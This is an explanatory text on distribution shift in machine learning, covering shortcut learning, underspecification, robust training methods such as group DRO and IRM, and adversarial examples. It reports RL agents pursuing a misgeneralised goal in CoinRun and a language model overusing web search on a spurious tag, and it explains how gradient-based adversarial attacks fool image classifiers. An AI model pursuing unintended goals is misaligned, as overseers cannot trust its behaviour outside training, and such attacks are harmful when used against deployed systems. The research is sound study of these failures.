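The researchers trained a pneumonia model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai only, 0.733 on those from NIH only and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined set.

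To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same mixture of hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are uncertain by nearly 0.1 either way, but the 0.26 gap in the second comparison is much larger.

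A study of road images also found that a stronger shortcut improved results on test images that shared it but worsened them on others. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on pictures of buses and trucks and varied the share of trucks that were white. Raising that share from 75% to 90% improved the result for trucks by 4.2% on test images with the same bias but lowered it by 21% on the original test images.

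Models trained on huge, varied image collections also learn shortcuts, but nobody can list the candidates in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from mistakes. They took 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out 194 in which a misleading cue seemed responsible. For instance, an umbrella in a sunny scene can lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each question they generated new images with and without the cue, and kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three leading models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue than without it.

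The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 original questions correctly, whereas guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Scores on the original questions were low partly because every question selected was one that GPT-4o had failed. The generated images are a fairer test, and the models scored between 23% and 51% on those containing the cue. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that broad training data had not removed shortcuts from the best models of that time.

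### An agent that searches when it sees a tag

In reinforcement learning, a shortcut can affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless label that looked like a reference to a web index.

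After training, the researchers put the same label on school mathematics problems. The model searched the web on 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% of problems without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed the change in behaviour.

The effect depended heavily on how often the cue was right in training. Another cue tested was an instruction about how to format the answer. When it always accompanied factual questions in training, needless searches on harder mathematics problems rose by 21.7 percentage points. They rose by about 12 points when it did so 80% or 90% of the time, and not at all at 70%. Cues that suggested programming, attached to the mathematics problems, did not cause similar overuse of code. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned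 to use that tool well, and this model had barely improved at mathematics during training. They trained one small model once per condition, so both the threshold and this explanation need confirmation.

### Models that tie on the test

When two rules fit the data equally well, the choice between them can depend on chance. If the background and the bird's shape each predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, a developer could train the same network twice and get a background classifier from one run and a shape classifier from the other, with identical test scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

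Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, as in the standard model of an epidemic. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each patient infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The first weeks of data determine only this difference. Values of $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, the starting value they gave the algorithm for $D$ determined the forecast.

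They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Average accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The small differences on the ordinary test did not predict which copies would do better on the pixelated images, so straight lines like those of Miller and colleagues cannot help a developer choose between models that score about the same on the ordinary test. A larger model first trained on 300 million images reached 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still varied several times more there than on the ordinary test.

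D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in practical systems. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A hundred copies of a language model that works out whom a pronoun refers to were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a copy's gender associations for occupations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

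Retraining a model with several random seeds helps to diagnose a failure. If every copy fails in the same way, as we would expect with the 95% background cue, the shortcut improves performance on the training data, and the developer needs different data or a different training objective. If the copies behave differently, some may already be acceptable, and the developer can find them by testing under the relevant conditions, without losing ordinary accuracy.

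### The coin at the end of the level

A reinforcement learning agent can fail in a related way while keeping its skills. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

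Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the task was underspecified, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Formally, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour is more probable under a model of agents that pursue some reward than under a model of policies that pursue none. The second condition excludes agents that get stuck. The researchers could calculate these probabilities only for a small grid world, where they correctly separated the two kinds of failure.

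Researchers need further tests to establish what an agent has learned to pursue. During training, the coin always lay next to a wall, so the agents might have been heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, an agent that reached it kept going right and passed through it in all 114 trials. Counting coins can also mislead, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava.

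Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. These results are more encouraging than the XOR theorem, but the researchers already knew which cue to vary. In another game, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, and nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

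### When is a shortcut a good predictor?

One can object that a shortcut is just a good predictor used outside its original setting. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the images a model will ever see, the background rule makes half as many mistakes as the shape rule, and a developer who insists on shape chooses a worse classifier. Some evidence supports this. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to resist the cues in SpuriVerse, its accuracy on questions with unfamiliar misleading cues rose to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by 14%, evidently because the cues had been helping it with ordinary images.

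The objection is right if the correlation holds wherever people use the model and they care only about average accuracy. The first condition need not hold exactly. If a share $q$ of the images comes from places where the background matches only half the time, the background rule's overall accuracy is $0.95 - 0.45q$, which beats the shape rule's 0.90 as long as $q$ is below 1/9. The second condition fails whenever the exceptions matter in themselves, for example if they are a group of patients.

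The objection also holds only if the shortcut improves the score. In CoinRun, an agent that went for the coin would have earned just as much reward in training, and in the stacked pictures the vehicles predicted the label as well as the digits did. When two rules score equally well in training, learning the one that is more likely to fail elsewhere does not raise average accuracy.

Even a correlation that always holds can be useless for the decision at hand. The pneumonia model did score 0.931 on the two hospitals combined, but a doctor at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai patients, so knowing the hospital doesn't help that doctor tell which of them have pneumonia. Zech and colleagues give the further example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could score well at every hospital, but it would miss new patients who haven't been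 treated yet.

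## Can training prepare a model for conditions it has not seen?

A developer who expects conditions to change can alter the training, for instance by giving more weight to rare cases or by using data from several places. Every such method assumes something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones, because the training data alone cannot determine that relationship.

### What theory allows

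Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard result in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier with two labels and any rule $h$ in a family of rules $H$,

$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda$$

The first term is the rule's error rate under the training distribution. $D$ is a distance between the two distributions. Any two rules in $H$ disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and $D$ is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules. $\lambda$ is the sum of the old and new error rates for the best joint rule, $h^*$, the rule in $H$ that minimises this sum.

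The proof takes three steps. If $h$ is wrong about a new input, then either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree. The share of new inputs on which they disagree can exceed the share of old inputs on which they disagree by at most $D$. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $D$ gives the bound.

In the bird classifier example, the background rule is 95% accurate on the old images and the shape rule is 90% accurate, and they disagree on 14% of those images. In a new place where the background matches the bird half the time, they disagree on 50%, so $D$ is 36 points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, with 10% in each place, so $\lambda$ is 20 points. The bound on error in the new place is 61% for the background rule, whose actual error there is 50%, and 66% for the shape rule, whose actual error is 10%. Both bounds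 are correct, but they rank the rules in the wrong order. Because $D$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every rule in the family, choosing the rule with the lowest bound is just empirical risk minimisation.

A developer can estimate $D$ without new labels by running the rules on new images and counting disagreements. This does not work for $\lambda$. If the two labels were swapped in the new place, the images and $D$ would stay the same, but $\lambda$ would rise from 20 points to 55.

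In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David and other colleagues proved that if only one of $D$ and $\lambda$ is small, no algorithm can guarantee success without labels from the new conditions, even if the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, suppose a new stall sells only a purple variety of mango that the shopper has never tasted. The purple mangoes could all be good or all be bad, and the shopper's records fit both possibilities. Any rule's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them the rule is wrong at least half the time. The shopper could find out which case is true by tasting one purple mango, but not by collecting more records from the old stall.

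Partial knowledge of the shift can help prepare a model for it. Li and colleagues analysed distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest average loss over all distributions within some radius $r$ of the training data. Their bound includes only the part of the distance to the new distribution that exceeds $r$, so a distance of 5 with a radius of 2 leaves 3. However, another term in the bound grows with $r$, because a model trained for many possible shifts does less well on any particular one. Choosing a good radius therefore requires some idea of how large the shift will be.

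### Protecting the worst group

Group DRO considers only changes in the mix of known groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks to minimise the average loss on whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathrm{loss}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The loss on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the worst group's loss. For the bird images, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The background rule is wrong on every image in two of the groups, while the shape rule is wrong on 10% of the images in each group, so group DRO favours the shape rule. Someone has to label both the bird and the background in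 every training image, but the finished model doesn't need the background label.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs where gender partly predicts blond hair (CelebA), and on sentence pairs where words such as "never" partly predict a contradiction (MultiNLI). Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Group DRO, stopped early |
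|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO by itself made almost no difference on two of the datasets. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Training loss was therefore close to zero for every group, which left the method little to improve. Stopping early or strongly penalising large weights prevents this. Either one makes ordinary training worse for the rare groups, because when a network cannot fit every example, those groups are the first it fails to fit. Ordinary training with early stopping reached only 6.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Early-stopped group DRO had average accuracy one to four points lower than fully trained ordinary networks.

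Group DRO protects only the groups on the list. Suppose one rule has error rates of 10% and 20% on two listed groups and 10% on an unlisted one, and another has 15%, 15% and 60%. Group DRO picks the second rule because its worst listed error is lower, despite the 60% error on the unlisted group. If the groups are equally large, ordinary training picks the first. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) proved that any set of groups contains at least one whose omission either leaves ordinary training optimal for the remaining groups or allows a group DRO solution that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. This does not mean that every omission does harm. But lists go out of date, and Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where new variants and vaccination changed which patient groups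 mattered.

Some methods avoid group labels in training by giving more weight to examples that an ordinary model gets wrong. Many still use group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Gourabathina and colleagues tested their method without any group labels. It makes a small correction to the model's output, fitted mainly to examples where the model gave the true label a low probability. Worst-group accuracy rose by 6.1 points from 72.1% on intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where it was already 93.3%.

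### Looking for what stays the same

Group DRO can reject a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in one of the training groups. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to use a weaker signal, the variation in a shortcut's strength between data sources. In their example, a classifier is trained to distinguish cows from camels in photographs from two countries. Cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other.

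Suppose that camels are as common as cows and stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. A green background then indicates a cow with 80% probability in the first country and 90% in the second, so no single way of using the background is best in both. If the animal's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in both countries, the best way of using shape is the same in both. Group DRO with the countries as groups would still select the background, because its worst error rate is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would select shape, because it looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment (Arjovsky and colleagues' term for a separate data source).

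They approximate this condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{e} \Big[ R_e(f) + \kappa \, \big\| \nabla_{w} R_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

$R_e(f)$ is the average loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ scales the predictor's output. If changing $w$ slightly from 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor is not optimal there and the penalty is positive. A rule that predicts from the background with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, so the penalty is positive in both. The developer has to record which environment each example came from, but doesn't have to name the shortcut.

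The guarantee for invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires data from many environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others vary between environments. With linear predictors and unlimited data, IRM finds the right solution if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on the varying features. A photograph may have hundreds of varying features, but a developer may have data from only a few hospitals or countries.

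Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor on the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations reverse there. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can miss even simple invariances and generalise worse than ordinary training.

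### Reusing features and adding data

Correcting a finished model can take less computation than training a new one. In deep feature reweighting, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, the developer trains a network as usual, then retrains only its last layer on a set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This assumes that the network has already learned the right features and that its last layer gives too much weight to a shortcut, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. If the earlier layers do not represent the bird's shape, retraining the last layer cannot recover it. The developer needs group labels only for the balanced set, but the rarest group limits the set's size. If there are four groups and the rarest has eight examples, the set has 32 examples.

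Pretraining on broader data leaves the objective unchanged and is meant to make the training data more like future conditions. This depends on the larger collection containing something similar to those conditions. The tests of ImageNet models and CLIP showed that this approach can produce high accuracy on many kinds of images. It is much less clear that it helps a model with images unlike any in its training data.

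A developer who has unlabelled inputs from the new place can also use those. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do so. Alignment trains the network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both places. Pseudo-labelling uses the old model's predictions as labels for the new inputs. Kim and colleagues note that both tend to fail when new data are scarce or when the model relies on a shortcut. For example, a model that identifies birds by their background will label a duck on grass as a landbird, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake.

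Alignment can also do harm if the proportions of the labels change. Suppose 50% of slides at the old hospital and 80% at the new one show tumours, and the classifier reports a tumour in 50% of the old hospital's slides. If alignment makes the distribution of features identical at both hospitals, the classifier will also report a tumour in 50% of the new hospital's slides, so it must be wrong about at least 30% of them.

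Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use. One well-known method, Tent (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), recalculates the averages that a network uses to rescale its features, then changes a small number of weights to make its predictions on incoming inputs more confident. This can correct for a scanner that makes every slide slightly darker. The method relies on more confident predictions being more accurate, which is not the case when a model is confidently using a shortcut.

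### Do the special methods beat ordinary training?

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who had proposed IRM, published DomainBed, a set of common tests on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat many of the methods designed for unseen conditions. Earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so some of the reported gains may have come from those differences.

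In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods, and tuned every method the same way, using only data from the training conditions. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a model trained on data from the new conditions.

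| Task | New conditions | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | Another kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions (video and sound) | Humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | Operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | Another dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

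The best methods gained 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults. Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for these two tasks. It is hard to choose a method in advance, because the table shows which one was best only after the test. MBCD was the best method in the first row and the worst on motor faults, where it scored slightly below ordinary training. Even the best methods closed less than half of the gap to a model trained on the new conditions.

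The kind of shift matters too. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correlation shift, where a shortcut weakens or reverses, from diversity shift, where inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover. Methods that target shortcuts address correlation shift, while the form of the model can help with diversity shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of the training data for 40 numerical prediction tasks and tested models inside those regions. A model that adds up smooth functions of one or two features lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees.

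### Correcting shortcuts with few examples

Many tests of shortcut corrections use hundreds of examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the task harder. In most of their datasets they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with a shortcut that matched the label 98% of the time. This left eight training images and two validation images in each rare group. They trained networks from scratch and then applied five corrections. Worst-group accuracy for three of them was as follows:

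| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Tumour; hospital | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

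Last-layer retraining worked best on the follicle data, which were less extreme, with 93 training images in the smallest group. On most of the other tasks, the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly, so retraining had almost no errors to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended retraining on images the network had not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. Their results therefore probably understate how well last-layer retraining can work.

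Last-layer retraining and group DRO had the true group labels in these tests. Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the labels by clustering heatmaps of the image regions the network relied on. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so a person had to sort the clusters by eye. Even that failed for the hair-colour task. In one smiling group, only 20% of the inferred labels were right. On a second version of the tumour task, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with inferred ones.

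The method in the last column needs no group labels. It edits each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but in this study it was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method a different kind of outside help. Bender also helped develop this method. For the methods that use group labels, Delzer and Bender picked the final model by its average accuracy across the validation groups. This is unreliable because accuracy on a group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

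### When is it possible to remove a shortcut?

A shortcut can be difficult to find even when the training data contain enough information to identify it. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the label. The strength of this link varied between training environments. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on shifted data and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reached 72%. A model given the digits in grey, which therefore could not use colour, reached 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%.

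Four times as much data therefore improved ordinary training by 21 points, while switching to IRM at 500 examples improved it by 3. More data from a single unchanging source might not have helped as much, since here the link between colour and label differed between environments. Zhou and colleagues proved that if a shortcut has the same relation to the label in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features in their model. When the relation does vary, and the variation affects every shortcut, the number of examples needed from each environment grows in proportion to

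$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of stable ones, $E$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ the size of the variation between them. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. In simulations with 20 features, four of them stable, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of stable features that the method found from 20%, no better than guessing, to 100%.

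Computing time is a further obstacle. A computer can check all 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20, but there are about 41 billion ways to choose four out of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases where exhaustive search finds the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. That assumption is unproved, and the result is for the worst case. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

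Faster methods can succeed if the environments differ enough and the data also meet at least one of these conditions:

- Only a few features carry the stable signal.
- A statistical comparison of the environments clearly separates the stable directions in the data from the changing ones.
- Shortcuts change visibly in simple statistics, such as their correlation with the label, while stable features do not.
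- Stable features and shortcuts are uncorrelated within each environment, so a developer can test each feature separately.

A developer can partly check the third condition by calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. In the cow and camel example, the background's correlation is 0.6 in one country and 0.8 in the other, while the shape's is 0.5 in both. If no feature's correlation varies much, Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting data from more varied environments rather than more data from the same ones.

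Their results on Waterbirds support this advice. With a strong link between bird and background in training, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ordinary training and 79% for group DRO. When they removed the link shared by the environments, the figures rose to 84% and 87%. Ordinary training on the better data therefore beat group DRO on the biased data, without needing a group label for every image. However, the researchers had to know to vary the background.

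## Why can an imperceptible change flip a prediction?

The shifts so far can occur without anyone choosing inputs with a particular model in mind. When someone does, a change too small for people to notice can make the model wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They got AlexNet to classify a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

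Random changes do far less damage than changes chosen to cause errors. On handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 lowered a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than 15 times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, then altered test digits to fool the first. With changes of size 0.1, the second network got 43% of these digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. A good theory therefore has to explain why networks trained on different examples make the same mistakes.

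Szegedy and colleagues minimised the overall size of the change. Much later work instead limits how far each pixel value may move. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change $\delta$ is allowed if

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, 3072,$$

and the usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This can only overestimate the true figure, because a better attack might succeed. The limit is also a rough stand-in for what people can't notice, since moving a camera slightly can change many pixels by more than eight steps.

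### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w \cdot x$, so a change $\delta$ alters the score by $w \cdot \delta$:

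$$w \cdot (x + \delta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \delta$$

To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker increases every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and decreases every value that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. All the contributions then have the same sign. With $n$ input values and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8$$

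If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 4.8 can lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer from 90% to 7%. With the same weights but only two inputs, as for the mangoes, the score would move by 0.003. Random changes of plus or minus 8/255 mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.09 if all 3,072 weights are the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though nonlinear, respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, because this makes them easier to train. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction should increase the loss. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a visible change that leaves the digits legible, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of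 97.6%. The error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

This account also suggests why altered inputs that fool one model can fool another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in another. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

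One objection to the calculation, raised in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018), is that the original score $w \cdot x$ also grows with the number of inputs. A shift of 4.8 reverses a score of 2 but not a score of 10, so the number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether the prediction flips. However, the paper also concludes that linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples at all, which is hard to reconcile with the example of the 3s and 7s.

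The other objection is that real networks are not exactly linear. Many consist of many linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that networks bend more along the direction of attack than along random directions. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but many small changes could still add up, because a score can keep rising while its slope varies.

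The idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets has less support. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the smallest change that moved each one into another category, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary usually stayed close when they combined directions. In an ordinarily trained network, even the change in the 50th direction was hard to see. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions around an image, although 50 directions are a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

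### Features that people do not see

The linear account explains how small changes can add up, but not why training gives weight to patterns that such changes can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

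$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

and robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images but not on images altered by an attacker. For example, most photographs of frogs might share a faint texture that nobody notices and a small change can erase. A model trained by empirical risk minimisation will use the texture as readily as the frog's legs. Unlike the water behind the waterbirds, the texture may keep predicting the label in new places until someone deliberately removes it.

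To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which every label looked wrong. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different category, then gave it that category as its label. In one version they chose the new category at random. In the other they always used the next category on the list, so pictures that looked like dogs had the label "frog". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones:

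| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine groups of ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network that had learned from the visible content would classify real dogs as frogs and score close to zero, while guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. So the network must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. The random labels are weaker evidence because a little visible information can leak into the altered images, though this adds only a little accuracy.

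A second experiment used training images rebuilt to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy, and 21.9% robust accuracy against changes with a total length of up to 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. But the robust network used for the rebuilding had 70.9% robust accuracy, so most of its robustness did not carry over.

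Non-robust features also offer an explanation for why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since two networks trained on similar data can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that did not transfer between networks and were useless for training a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

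Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they should be called useful, arguing that truly useful features should be enough for learning good general representations of images. Neither point invalidates the relabelling result, which requires only that the features predict labels in the dataset.

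### Distance in many dimensions

Geometric explanations start from the number of input values. On an ordinary sphere with a radius of 1, about 3.5% of the surface lies within 0.035 of the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, about 95% does. If a classifier divides that sphere along the equator, a small change can move nearly any point into the other category. Any other boundary that divides the sphere in half leaves at least as many points close to the other side.

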